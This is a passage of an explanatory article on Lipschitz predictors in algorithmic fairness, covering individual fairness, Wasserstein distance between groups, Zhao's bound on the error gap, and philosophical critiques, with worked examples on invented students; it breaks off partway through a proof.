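# Lipschitz predictors: how a limit on sensitivity yields individual fairness and bounds the error gap between groups

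## Predictors, similar people and groups: the ideas needed

A predictor is *Lipschitz* if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input. The smallest such multiple is its Lipschitz constant. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) applied this condition to people, requiring similar predictions for similar people. Researchers now call this *individual fairness*. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) showed that the same constant also limits how much less accurate a predictor can be, on average, for one group than for another.

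Suppose a university wants to predict applicants' first-year grades from their school records. It might ask whether applicants with similar records get similar predictions, and whether the predictions are as accurate for women as for men. It can answer the first question by comparing only records and predictions. To answer the second, it needs to know applicants' genders and eventual grades. In a similar experiment, Zhao uses 1,823 records of law students to predict undergraduate grade average from features such as an admission test score and family income, with gender as the group.

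### Accuracy parity and statistical parity

A *predictor* h is a function that takes a person's *features* x, here the school grade average, and returns a number h(x), the predicted university grade. The *target* y is the university grade the student later earns. The *loss* is the size of the error on one student, |h(x) − y|.

The predictor h does not take the group label as an input. The journal version of the paper, Zhao (2023), calls such a predictor "attribute-blind". Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* that its predictions can still be biased, because other features correlate with the group label.

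The table below lists six invented students and two predictors. All grades are on a four-point scale. The flat predictor returns 3.5 for everybody, and the sloped predictor computes h(x) = 1.5 + 0.5x.

| Student | School grade x | University grade y | Flat: h(x) | Flat: loss | Sloped: h(x) | Sloped: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Beth | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
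| Clara | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| **Women, average** | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.5 | **0.2** | 3.2 | **0.1** |
| David | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Emil | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Frank | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| **Men, average** | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 | **0.6** | 3.0 | **0.1** |

The *group distributions* μ0 (women) and μ1 (men) are joint distributions of features and target. Here μ0 puts a weight of one third on each of the pairs (3.0, 3.1), (3.4, 3.3) and (3.8, 3.5), and μ1 puts the same weight on each of the three men's pairs.

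The *error gap* is the absolute difference between the average losses of the two groups. It is 0.4 for the flat predictor and zero for the sloped one. *Accuracy parity* requires the error gap to be zero or, since exact equality is rare in practice, at most a stated tolerance. Chi and colleagues give the example of a health care system that predicts medical spending, where the people who rely on it do not want its errors to be much larger for one demographic group. They use squared loss, which would make the flat predictor's gap 0.32 instead of 0.4.

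*Statistical parity*, also known as demographic parity, requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups and does not depend on the target. For yes-or-no decisions, this means both groups must receive positive outcomes at the same rate. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a positive outcome to 80% of one group and 40% of the other, a gap of 0.4. For numerical predictions, the whole distribution must match, not just the average.

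Each predictor in the table satisfies only one of the two requirements. The flat predictor satisfies statistical parity because it predicts 3.5 for everybody, but its average error is three times as large for men as for women. The sloped predictor satisfies accuracy parity but fails statistical parity, because its predictions are on average 0.2 higher for women than for men. A perfect predictor would also fail statistical parity, because the women in this example earn higher grades.

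The sloped predictor also shows a weakness of accuracy parity. Its predictions are 0.1 too low for every woman and 0.1 too high for every man, but the error gap is still zero because the absolute loss ignores the sign of the error.

### The Lipschitz constant as a steepest slope

Zhao writes the Lipschitz condition as

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ ρ · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair x, x′,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two people's features. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest ρ for which this holds. With a single feature it is easy to picture. Draw the graph of h, pick any two points on it and join them with a straight line. The constant is the steepest slope, up or down, that any such line can have.

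For the sloped predictor, every line has the same slope. Anna and Beth differ by 0.4 in school grade and by 0.2 in prediction, so this slope, and therefore ρ, is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The flat predictor has ρ = 0.

Suppose the sloped predictor is bent upwards, so that it still rises from 2.8 to 3.0 between school grades of 2.6 and 3.0, but then rises from 3.0 to 3.6 between 3.0 and 3.4. The two slopes are 0.5 and 1.5. A line from end to end has slope 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, but the condition has to hold for every pair of students, so the constant is the slope of the steepest stretch, 1.5. A predictor with a jump has no finite constant. If it returns 2.8 for school grades below 3.0 and 3.2 from 3.0 upwards, two students on either side of 3.0 can have almost identical grades and still receive predictions 0.4 apart, however small the difference between their grades.

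With several features, someone has to choose a *similarity measure*, which combines differences in, say, test score and family income into one distance. Zhao uses straight-line distance for illustration and notes that the results extend to any metric. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) say that similarity is usually measured on non-sensitive features, excluding attributes such as gender. The original condition of Dwork and colleagues has no separate ρ, so the scale of the similarity measure sets the limit on sensitivity. Taturyan and colleagues give the current general form, with an explicit constant and a free choice of distance for both people and predictions.

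### The distance between two groups

One can measure how far apart two groups are by pairing members of one with members of the other and averaging the distances within the pairs. A *coupling* is a pairing that uses up both groups exactly. If the groups differ in size, some people's weight must be split between several partners. For example, with two women and three men, each woman has half of her group's weight and each man has a third of his, so a third of the total weight might pair a woman with one man and her remaining sixth might pair her with another.

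The *Wasserstein distance* W1 is the smallest average distance over all couplings. *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (De Angelis and Gray, 2021) uses an older picture, in which one distribution is a pile of soil to be moved until it has the shape of the other. W1 is the least total work this takes, where work is the amount of soil multiplied by the distance it travels, so W1 is also called the "earthmover distance".

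Here are three couplings of the six students, using only their school grades.

| Pairing | Distances | Average |
|---|---|---|
| In order: Anna–David, Beth–Emil, Clara–Frank | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Equal grades first: Anna–Emil, Beth–Frank, Clara–David | 0, 0, 1.2 | 0.40 |
| In reverse order: Anna–Frank, Beth–Emil, Clara–David | 0.4, 0.4, 1.2 | 0.67 |

The women's average school grade is 0.4 higher than the men's, so the signed differences in any coupling average 0.4, and the absolute differences must average at least 0.4. Two quite different couplings reach this minimum, so W1 is 0.4.

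On a line nobody has to search. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, state the general rule: the best pairing matches values at the same percentile, which here means pairing in order. The result is also an area. For each group, draw the cumulative distribution curve F(t), the share of the group with a grade of t or less. Then

W1 = ∫ |F0(t) − F1(t)| dt,

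the area between the two curves. The men's curve steps up by a third at 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4, and the women's at 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8. Between 2.6 and 3.8 the men's curve is always exactly one third higher, so the area is 1.2 × 1/3 = 0.4. It splits into three rectangles, each 0.4 wide and a third high, one for each pair in the ordered coupling. *Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy* (2025) illustrates the same match between rectangles and moves.

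*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) gives a short proof of the formula. The distance between two grades is the length of the interval of thresholds t between them. At a threshold of 3.2, two thirds of the men but only one third of the women are at or below it, so every coupling must put at least a third of the pairs on opposite sides. At any other threshold, the minimum share of pairs on opposite sides is likewise the height difference between the two curves. Adding up these minimums over all thresholds shows that the average distance within pairs is at least the area between the curves for every coupling, and pairing the grades in order gives exactly that area.

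De Angelis and Gray note that W1 equals the difference in means if one group is ahead at every percentile. If each group is ahead at some percentiles, W1 can be larger. For example, two students with grades of 2.8 and 3.2 have the same mean as two with 2.4 and 3.6, yet W1 between the pairs is 0.4. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) proves that W1 is never smaller than the difference in means. The paper also points out that W1 depends on the scale of measurement. Converting the students' grades from a four-point to a hundred-point scale raises W1 from 0.4 to 10.

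W1 also sets a minimum error for predictors that satisfy statistical parity. Zhao proves that the average losses of the two groups must then add up to at least the W1 distance between their target distributions. For the university grades in the table, that distance is again 0.4. Predicting 3.1 for everybody meets this limit exactly, with an average loss of 0.2 in each group. This achieves both statistical parity and accuracy parity, but with twice the error of the sloped predictor.

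The bound on the error gap uses the distance between μ0 and μ1, which include both feature and target, so each student is a point in the plane. When the students are paired in order, each woman differs from her partner by 0.4 in school grade and 0.4 in university grade, a straight-line distance of √(0.16 + 0.16) ≈ 0.57. The average points of the two groups are also 0.57 apart, so no coupling can have a smaller average distance, and W1(μ0, μ1) ≈ 0.57. In general, people with more than one coordinate have no natural order to sort by. For a finite set of people, finding the best coupling is then a linear program, which is how Dwork and colleagues define the earthmover distance.

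### What goes into the predictor and what goes into the loss

Zhao's argument needs a function that is Lipschitz in features and target together. It is easy to take this for a claim about the predictor, as if h used the target. It does not. The predictor takes x alone, and at the time of prediction y does not exist yet, since no applicant has sat a university exam. The function that takes both is the loss,

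ℓ(x, y) = |h(x) − y|,

which the university can compute only later, once it knows the grades.

Anna and Emil both have a school average of 3.0, so any predictor that uses only this feature must give them the same prediction. But Anna earned 3.1 and Emil 2.9, so their losses under the flat predictor are 0.4 and 0.6. Lowering ρ cannot remove that difference, because the flat predictor's Lipschitz constant is already zero. Any limit on how fast the loss can change must therefore allow for changes in the target as well as in the features.

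Zhao showed that the error gap is at most √(ρ² + 1) · W1(μ0, μ1), where W1(μ0, μ1) is the distance between the groups. The factor √(ρ² + 1) equals 1 when ρ is zero and is close to ρ when ρ is large. Dwork and colleagues had already shown that the earthmover distance between two groups limits how much a Lipschitz classifier's outcomes can differ between them. Zhao's bound concerns errors, so the distance must also include the target.

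For the six students, the flat predictor's error gap can be at most 1 × 0.57 = 0.57, and is actually 0.4. For the sloped predictor, the limit is √1.25 × 0.57 ≈ 0.63, and the gap is zero. The flat predictor has the smaller constant and so the lower limit, but its gap is larger.

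## The Lipschitz condition as a rule for treating similar people alike

Dwork and colleagues wrote their condition for decisions, such as whether to admit an applicant or which credit card offer to show a visitor to a website. A Lipschitz condition is hard to apply to such decisions because the output jumps at an admission cut-off, and a predictor with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What’s Individual about Individual Fairness?*, point out that if people's features vary continuously, without gaps, the only yes-or-no rules that satisfy a Lipschitz condition give everybody the same answer.

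Dwork and colleagues avoid this by using lotteries. A mapping M gives each person x a probability distribution Mx over the possible outcomes, for example a 70% chance of admission and a 30% chance of rejection. The condition is

D(Mx, Mx′) ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair of people x, x′,

where d is the similarity measure and D is a distance between two probability distributions. The similarity measure must never be negative, must be the same in both directions and must be zero between a person and herself. It may also be zero between two different people, who must then get exactly the same lottery.

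### Two ways to compare lotteries

The simpler choice for D is the *total variation* distance,

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

where the sum runs over all outcomes a. With only two outcomes, this is just the difference between the two people's chances of admission. Fleisher (2021), in *What’s Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of two applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores, one of them from a less wealthy family. A similarity measure that ignores wealth puts them 0.01 apart. An algorithm trained on past admissions gives one a score of 0.9 and the other 0.7. The total variation distance is 0.2, far more than 0.01, so the algorithm violates the condition.

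The other choice compares ratios of probabilities. This *relative* measure is

D∞(P, Q) = the largest value, over all outcomes a, of |log(P(a) / Q(a))|.

Fleisher's two applicants are rejected with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3. The ratio is three, so D∞ is log 3 ≈ 1.10. The two measures differ most for rare outcomes. Suppose one student has a 1.1% chance of a scholarship and another has 0.1%. The total variation distance is only 0.01, but the first student's chance is eleven times as large, so D∞ is about 2.4. If the students are 0.05 apart, the total variation version allows this difference, but the relative version allows a ratio of at most e^0.05, or about 1.05.

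Dwork and colleagues lean towards the relative measure. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the similarity measure must be scaled to put very different people close to 1 apart. The relative measure has no upper limit and does not need this scaling, since a distance far above 1 constrains the mapping very little. It is also stricter, because for a given d, every mapping that satisfies the relative version also satisfies the total variation version. With the relative measure, the condition generalises *differential privacy*, a rule under which two databases that differ in one person's record must produce almost the same answers.

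### Minimising cost under the condition

Many mappings satisfy the condition for a given similarity measure, and Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker's interests choose among them. Let L(x, a) be the cost to the decision-maker of giving outcome a to person x. They call L a loss function, but it does not have to measure a prediction error. It can express any preference. The problem is then to

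minimise the average over all people x of Σ Mx(a) · L(x, a),
subject to D(Mx, Mx′) ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair.

The unknowns are the probabilities Mx(a), and the loss is a weighted sum of them. The constraints are also linear. With two outcomes and total variation, they keep the difference between two people's chances of admission within ±d(x, x′). With the relative measure, they are Mx(a) ≤ e^d(x, x′) · Mx′(a), where e^d(x, x′) is a constant because d is given in advance. The problem is therefore a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

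Suppose the university has to decide on Anna, Beth and Clara, whose school grades are 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8. It sets the distance between two applicants at half their difference in grade, so Anna and Beth are 0.2 apart, Beth and Clara are 0.2 apart, and Anna and Clara are 0.4 apart. It wants to reject Anna and admit the other two, and it counts a loss of 1 for each wrong decision.

| Rule | Anna's chance | Beth's chance | Clara's chance | Expected total cost | Satisfies the condition |
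|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The university's preference | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Admit everybody | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| A solution of the linear program | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | yes |

Beth's chance of admission can exceed Anna's by at most 0.2, so under any permitted rule the expected losses from admitting Anna and rejecting Beth add up to at least 0.8. The lottery has a lower expected loss than the best constant rule. But because it must treat Anna much like Beth, it admits her more often than not, although the university would rather reject her.

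Dwork and colleagues have a trusted party solve this problem because they do not trust the decision-maker to do it. In their main example, an online advertising network holds the data on visitors, and a credit card company wants to choose which offers they see. The network is the trusted party and solves the problem, while the company supplies only L. The constraint still applies, however strongly the company prefers some customers.

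The program needs a constraint for every pair of people, which would mean about 1.66 million constraints for the 1,823 law students in Zhao's data. It also produces lotteries only for the people on the list, so new applicants would require a method for extending them.

Later steps preserve the condition if they use no information about the person except the outcome. Suppose the lottery places applicants on a high, middle or low list, and a second office then admits 90%, 50% and 10% of the people on these lists, at random. One applicant's chances for the three lists are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, a total variation distance of 0.1. Their chances of admission are 0.62 and 0.58, a difference of 0.04. The second office treats everybody on the same list alike, so only the 0.1 of probability that the two applicants don't share can make their chances of admission differ.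 Dwork and colleagues prove that the condition is preserved for both choices of D and for any such later step, random or not.

A decision rule that applies a threshold to a fair numerical score may still be unfair, as Räz (2023) notes in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite decisions. This is consistent with the result on later steps, because the two scores are close as numbers but not as lotteries. Each person receives her own score with certainty, so the total variation distance between the two lotteries is 1, the maximum. If the university instead used the scores as chances of admission, the two applicants would get nearly equal treatment.

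### What the constant allows

With the Lipschitz constant ρ written out, the condition becomes D(Mx, Mx′) ≤ ρ · d(x, x′). If ρ = 2 and two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of admission may differ by at most 0.1, so if one has a chance of 0.7, the other must have between 0.6 and 0.8. Fleisher's two applicants are 0.01 apart, so their chances may differ by at most 0.02. Their chances actually differ by 0.2, which the condition would allow only if ρ were at least 20. Since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, a constant of 2 restricts only pairs who are less than 0.5 apart.

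A constant predictor satisfies the condition for every ρ and every similarity measure, because its predictions never differ. This guarantees that the linear program has a solution. It also shows that the condition requires similar treatment for similar people but allows dissimilar people to be treated the same.

Taturyan and colleagues prove that a predictor h satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant ρ exactly when it is stable at every scale r > 0. Stability at scale r means that no rule T that moves each person by a distance of at most r can change anyone's prediction by more than ρr. A typing error in a school record, for example, might move a person in this way.

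If h is Lipschitz, moving a person by at most r changes her prediction by at most ρr. For the converse, let x and x′ be any two people at distance r. One permitted rule moves x to where x′ is and leaves everybody else in place. Stability then implies that h(x) and h(x′) differ by at most ρr, which is the Lipschitz condition for this pair. The converse requires stability at every scale, since a limit at r = 0.4 alone would permit a jump of 0.4ρ between two people with almost identical records.

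The equivalence gives ρ a second practical meaning, as a limit on how much an error in a person's data can change her prediction, but it adds no new protection. If ρ = 0.5 and the university has recorded an applicant's school grade wrongly by 0.1, the error changes her predicted grade by at most 0.05. If every person's input changes by at most r, pairing each old prediction with the same person's new one gives a coupling with an average distance of at most ρr, so the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of old and new predictions is also at most ρr.

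### Who is similar to whom

The Lipschitz condition can be applied only after someone has chosen the similarity measure d. Dwork and colleagues say that d should ideally reflect who is truly similar for the task at hand. If that is unknown, it should be the best approximation society can agree on. They expect a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They also call the availability of such a measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework.

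Their defence is that institutions already use similarity measures without announcing them. Lenders compare people by credit score, and some colleges compare applicants by a combination of grades and test scores. Dwork and colleagues also mention AALIM, a system that helped cardiologists by finding patients similar to the one being treated. Fleisher doubts that such a medical measure would work for individual fairness, because it is unlikely to contain the necessary judgements about fairness.

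The choice of units alone can change who counts as similar. For example, we could compare three applicants by the straight-line distance between them in two features, school grade and family income.

| Applicant | School grade | Family income | Distance from Greta, income in thousands of dollars | Distance from Greta, income in tens of thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 3.0 | $40,000 | 0 | 0 |
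| Hanna | 3.8 | $41,000 | 1.28 | 0.81 |
| Ida | 3.0 | $44,000 | 4.00 | 0.40 |

Greta is more similar to Hanna when income is measured in thousands, and to Ida when it is measured in tens of thousands. With ρ = 0.5, Greta's and Ida's predicted grades can differ by up to 2.0 on the first scale but only 0.2 on the second. No change in ρ can undo the effect of rescaling one feature, because the rescaling changes that feature's weight relative to the others. If every distance were instead multiplied by the same number, dividing ρ by that number would keep the limits the same.

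A weighted distance makes this choice visible. The usual form, the *Mahalanobis distance*, is

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ W (x − x′)),

where W is a table of weights. The entries on its diagonal set the importance of each feature, and the others adjust for features that overlap, such as two scores on similar tests. A weight of zero on family income turns "wealth is irrelevant" into a strict requirement: two applicants who differ only in wealth are at distance zero and must get the same prediction.

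Some researchers apply the condition only to pairs within a certain distance τ of each other. In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, Zhao and Ng (2026) note that if τ is too small, many people have nobody to be compared with, and if it is too large, the comparisons include people who are not meaningfully alike. They propose a looser test, which compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of her neighbours' predictions. If all pairs within τ satisfy the Lipschitz condition, nobody's prediction can differ from this average by more than ρτ. The converse does not hold, since someone with a prediction of 3.0 and two equally weighted neighbours at 2.5 and 3.5 matches the average exactly but differs from each neighbour by 0.5. An advantage of the looser test is that it identifies a particular person who may have been treated inconsistently, whereas the original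 condition identifies a pair.

### Learning the measure from people

Even if nobody can write down the weights, people may be able to reveal them through their judgements. Dwork and colleagues had already asked how many questions to an expensive panel of experts it would take to approximate the right measure. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) constructs approximations of the measure from a limited number of questions to a human "fairness arbiter", who must know the field and be free of explicit bias.

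People must be able to answer the questions. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that even experts find it hard to say how similar two people are, but easier to say who is equally deserving. It records these judgements in a graph that links each pair of people who should be treated similarly. The method needs judgements about only a small sample of people, and none about new applicants. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) learns a measure of similarity from comparisons among three people, such as whether Anna is more like Beth or Clara. It allows for wrong answers by using the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose between two options at random, with probabilities that depend on the strength of each option.

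*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) tried the idea on real judgements. COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and some US judges use it in bail decisions. The researchers recruited 29 people in the United States who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed the attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. Each of the 20 saw the demographic details and criminal history of the same 200 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and rated on a five-point scale how likely each defendant was to commit another crime within two years. Their accuracy was 62.4%, about the same as in earlier studies of this task.

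Wang and colleagues then fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the ratings with three methods, using 140 defendants for fitting and 60 for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The learned distances were only slightly better than straight-line distance for predicting a defendant's rating from the five most similar defendants. The improvement was much clearer when the test was whether defendants with close ratings were placed closer together than defendants with distant ratings.

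Wang and colleagues repeated the second test with scores from the COMPAS tool in place of human ratings. The error rate was 40% for straight-line distance and 38% for the best learned measure. When they counted only comparisons with a gap of more than four points between scores, the rates were 35% and 30%. The improvement is modest, although they describe it as a large margin. They report a variation of three to four percentage points around each figure, so the first difference, of two points, is smaller than the variation, and the second, of five, is only a little larger.

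A more basic problem is that the study assumes people's ratings of risk capture their idea of fairness, so two defendants count as similar if they look equally likely to reoffend. Somebody might consider two defendants equally risky and still believe that they deserve different treatment. The participants' own bail decisions suggest that risk alone did not determine how they thought defendants should be treated. On average they would have granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but one participant would have granted it to 76.5% of such defendants and another to none.

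Collecting more judgements would reduce such noise, but Fleisher objects that human errors are often systematic. If every juror rates the defendants of one group half a point too high, the average will be half a point too high however many jurors are asked. A measure learned from these ratings would then include the bias as if it were a fact about similarity. Fleisher concludes that researchers should use learned measures only together with group criteria, which can reveal a bias that appears only in the aggregate. This seems right, at least where the raters can see or guess a person's group, as they could in this study.

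### The moral judgement inside the measure

Fleisher argues that even if the judges had no biases, the condition would still depend on a moral judgement it cannot supply. He compares two universities. The first trains an algorithm on past decisions that favoured white applicants. Its predictions of success turn out to be accurate, because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The second adds points to Black applicants' test scores to make up for possible bias in the test and for less access to preparation. For each university, one can construct a similarity measure under which its algorithm satisfies the condition. The second university's measure, for example, would treat a white applicant with a test score of 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250 as close. Telling the two cases apart requires a judgement about when it is fair to take race into account,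 and someone has to make that judgement before the measure exists. Ben-David and colleagues similarly complain that the condition "outsources" the question of fairness to the search for a similarity function.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, objects to similarity measures produced by machine learning. Suppose a second algorithm finds the features that best predict the target, and people count as similar if they share those features. The second algorithm must then be fair as well. If we test its fairness with the Lipschitz condition, we need another similarity measure, which starts an infinite regress. If we use some other test, it is unclear why we should not apply that test to the first algorithm directly. Eva adds that many models can be equally accurate while relying on different features, which leaves several rival measures and no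 principled way to choose between them. Dwork and colleagues suggested letting people choose the measure that applies to them. Eva replies that an optimistic member of a minority might pick one that ignores racial bias, which would hardly make the algorithm fair.

The regress arises only for measures that an algorithm derives from predictive features. A regulator who declares family wealth irrelevant to admissions avoids it, but she makes a moral judgement, as Fleisher says. Dwork and colleagues would accept this, since they want the measure to be public so that people can argue about it. Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, traces this idea to the philosopher John Rawls's view that people have good reason to accept the results if they agree in advance on the rules by which all of them will be judged.

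Fleisher considers the reply that the measure is a useful way to collect moral judgements. The regulator makes one decision about wealth, which the condition turns into a testable requirement for every pair of applicants. Fleisher finds this promising but denies that it rescues the condition as a definition of fairness. He seems right on both points, since the condition does not determine what is fair but can be used to check whether a university has departed from its own stated view of what is relevant.

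Fleisher also worries that some values have no common scale. In one example, an admissions committee cannot decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Both have a test score of 1300. Claire retakes the test and gets 1320, which clearly improves her application, but the committee still cannot decide. Fleisher measures each applicant's distance from an ideal student. If indecision means equal distance, Bridget is as far from the ideal as Claire is both before and after the retake. But the higher score moves Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of distances can satisfy all three comparisons.

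A defender can reply that the committee's failure to choose shows only that it regards neither applicant as better, not that the two are equally far from the ideal. The Lipschitz condition also does not require the measure to rank anybody. But any exact number for the distance between Bridget and Claire will still be partly arbitrary. Fleisher suggests ordering people by similarity without numbers where possible, but the limit on sensitivity would then lose its precision, since there would be no distance to multiply by ρ.

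### Unfair predictors that satisfy the condition

Even when people agree on how to measure similarity, the condition allows bad decisions. A university satisfies it by rejecting every applicant, and a court satisfies it by raising everyone's fair risk score by the same amount without justification. Fleisher considers both decisions unfair and concludes that similar treatment is at best necessary for fairness.

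Whether these cases count against the condition depends on what fairness is. Ben-David and colleagues hold that a decision about one person can be right or wrong, but is unfair only in relation to how others fare. On their view, if the university rejects an able applicant along with everybody else, it makes a mistake, perhaps a grave one, but does not treat her unfairly. Fleisher replies that nobody would correct the applicant if she called the rejection unfair. The disagreement is partly about the word "unfair", and either way the university needs some other standard, such as accuracy, to rule out rejecting everyone.

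Ben-David and colleagues object that the condition does not identify who is treated unfairly. It shows that admission chances of 0.9 and 0.7 are too far apart for two similar applicants, but not which applicant has a grievance. Ranking admission above rejection would provide that information.

Räz looks for manipulations that harm one group more than another and still satisfy the condition. His first manipulation compresses part of the scale. Suppose a company scores job applicants between 0 and 1. It changes all scores between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4 and lowers all higher scores by 0.1. No two applicants' scores end up further apart than before, so the new scores satisfy the condition if the old ones did. If group A has scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and group B has 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, group A's average falls by 0.1 and group B's by only 0.03, because more of group A scored above 0.4.

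The second device folds the scale. The company reverses the order of scores between 0.5 and 0.6, so that 0.5 stays the same and 0.6 becomes 0.4, and lowers all higher scores by 0.2. Again, no distance between scores grows, but the applicant who had 0.6 now ranks below the one who had 0.5. The condition allows this because it limits only the distances between predictions.

Both devices need groups with different score distributions, because the manipulation hurts groups with similar distributions alike, as Räz acknowledges. Dwork and colleagues' theorem supports this, since it limits the difference in average treatment between groups by the earthmover distance between their distributions. The manipulations also reduce accuracy, though less than universal rejection does.

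Räz's other argument concerns the distance measure. If the records are detailed enough to distinguish every individual, one could set the distance between any two different people at 1. Chances of admission can never differ by more than 1, so with ρ = 1 every mapping satisfies the condition. A measure that puts great weight on individual peculiarities has a similar effect but is harder to spot. Räz considers the reply that choosing the measure explicitly is the point of the framework, and grants it some merit. He answers that it does not explain why people should state their view of fairness as a distance. They might also want to require that the order of applicants be preserved, and he recommends combining such requirements with group criteria.

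### Base rate tracking as an alternative

Eva would keep the idea behind the condition and apply it to groups. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the property the algorithm predicts, such as defaulting on a loan. *Base rate tracking* requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 30% of one group and 20% of another default, the average scores should differ by 0.1.

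Eva splits base rate tracking into two requirements, that the difference in average scores be no greater than the difference in base rates, and that it be no smaller. The first has the same form as the Lipschitz condition, with groups in place of individuals, base rates in place of features and a constant of 1. The second would correspond to a rule that dissimilar people must be treated dissimilarly. Dwork and colleagues' definition has no such rule, but Eva thinks it is just as well motivated. For the six students in the previous section, the women's university grades are on average 0.4 higher than the men's. If we apply base rate tracking to averages instead of shares, it would require the average predictions to differ by 0.4 too. The difference is zero for the flat predictor and 0.2 for the sloped one, so both meet the first requirement but not the second.

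This criterion is attractive because nobody has to invent a similarity measure. Two groups are similar to the extent that their base rates are, and one can estimate base rates from data. However, base rates raise a moral problem of their own, since a group may default more often because lenders have long discriminated against it. Eva answers that the criterion is for judging the algorithm, not the history behind the data, and that a similarity measure built from predictive features would reflect the same history.

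Averages also hide how individuals within a group are treated. Suppose a lender swaps the risk scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified applicant from the same group. The group's average stays the same, so the swap does not affect base rate tracking, but it violates the Lipschitz condition if other applicants with similar qualifications kept their proper scores. Eva replies that the condition can detect the swap only with a suitable measure of similarity, which he thinks nobody has, and that the swap does not disadvantage the group as a whole. Other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would detect repeated swaps.

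That reply is weaker for a single swap, which in a group of 1,000 can change the error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little for any audit to notice. Ben-David and colleagues stress that two people are always enough to prove a violation of the Lipschitz condition. The well-qualified applicant needs only one similar person with a much better score, and a measure of similarity on which both sides agree.

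## From a Lipschitz predictor to a Lipschitz loss

The Lipschitz condition limits how far apart two people's predictions can be, but a claim about accuracy requires a similar limit on their errors. In the first half of the proof, Zhao shows that if the predictor h has Lipschitz constant ρ, then the loss ℓ(x, y) = |h(x) − y| has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(ρ² + 1) as a function of features and target together. In the second half, Zhao uses this limit for individuals to derive one for group averages.

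### The proof line by line

Take two people with features x and x′ and targets y and y′. Write Δx = ‖x − x′‖ for the distance between their features and Δy = |y − y′| for the distance between their targets. Then

|ℓ(x, y) − ℓ(x′, y′)|

≤ |(h(x) − y) − (h(x′) − y′)| (reverse triangle inequality)

≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| + |y − y′| (triangle inequality)

≤ ρ · Δx + Δy (Lipschitz condition)

≤ √(ρ² + 1) · √(Δx² + Δy²) (Cauchy–Schwarz inequality).

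The loss is the absolute error, so it ignores whether a prediction is too high or too low. By the *reverse triangle inequality*, two losses never differ by more than the signed errors do, so we can take the errors out of their absolute values and compare the predictions. The two differences are equal if both predictions are too high, both are too low, or one is exactly right. Otherwise the losses differ by less. For example, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 differ by 0.2 but give equal losses.

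We can regroup the terms as (h(x) − h(x′)) − (y − y′). The Lipschitz condition applies only to the difference in predictions, so we use the *triangle inequality* to separate it from the difference in targets. The inequality is an equality if the two differences have opposite signs, so that the person with the higher prediction has the lower target, or if either difference is zero.

The Lipschitz condition then bounds the difference between two people's predictions by ρ times the distance between their features. This is the only line that uses any property of h, and it holds with equality when both people are on the steepest stretch of the predictor. For the bent predictor described earlier, with ρ = 1.5, the condition allows David's and Emil's predictions to differ by up to 0.6, but they differ by 0.2.

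At this point we have a limit, but it is a weighted sum of two distances, and W1(μ0, μ1) uses a single distance between points in the joint space. The *Cauchy–Schwarz inequality* converts one into the other. It holds that the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and here the vectors are (ρ, 1) and (Δx, Δy). One can check it directly, since

(ρ² + 1)(Δx² + Δy²) − (ρ · Δx + Δy)² = (Δx − ρ · Δy)²,

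which is never negative. It is zero exactly when Δx = ρ · Δy.

We can compare Clara and David to see how much each line can add. Clara has a school grade of 3.8 and a university grade of 3.5, and David has 2.6 and 2.7, so Δx = 1.2 and Δy = 0.8.

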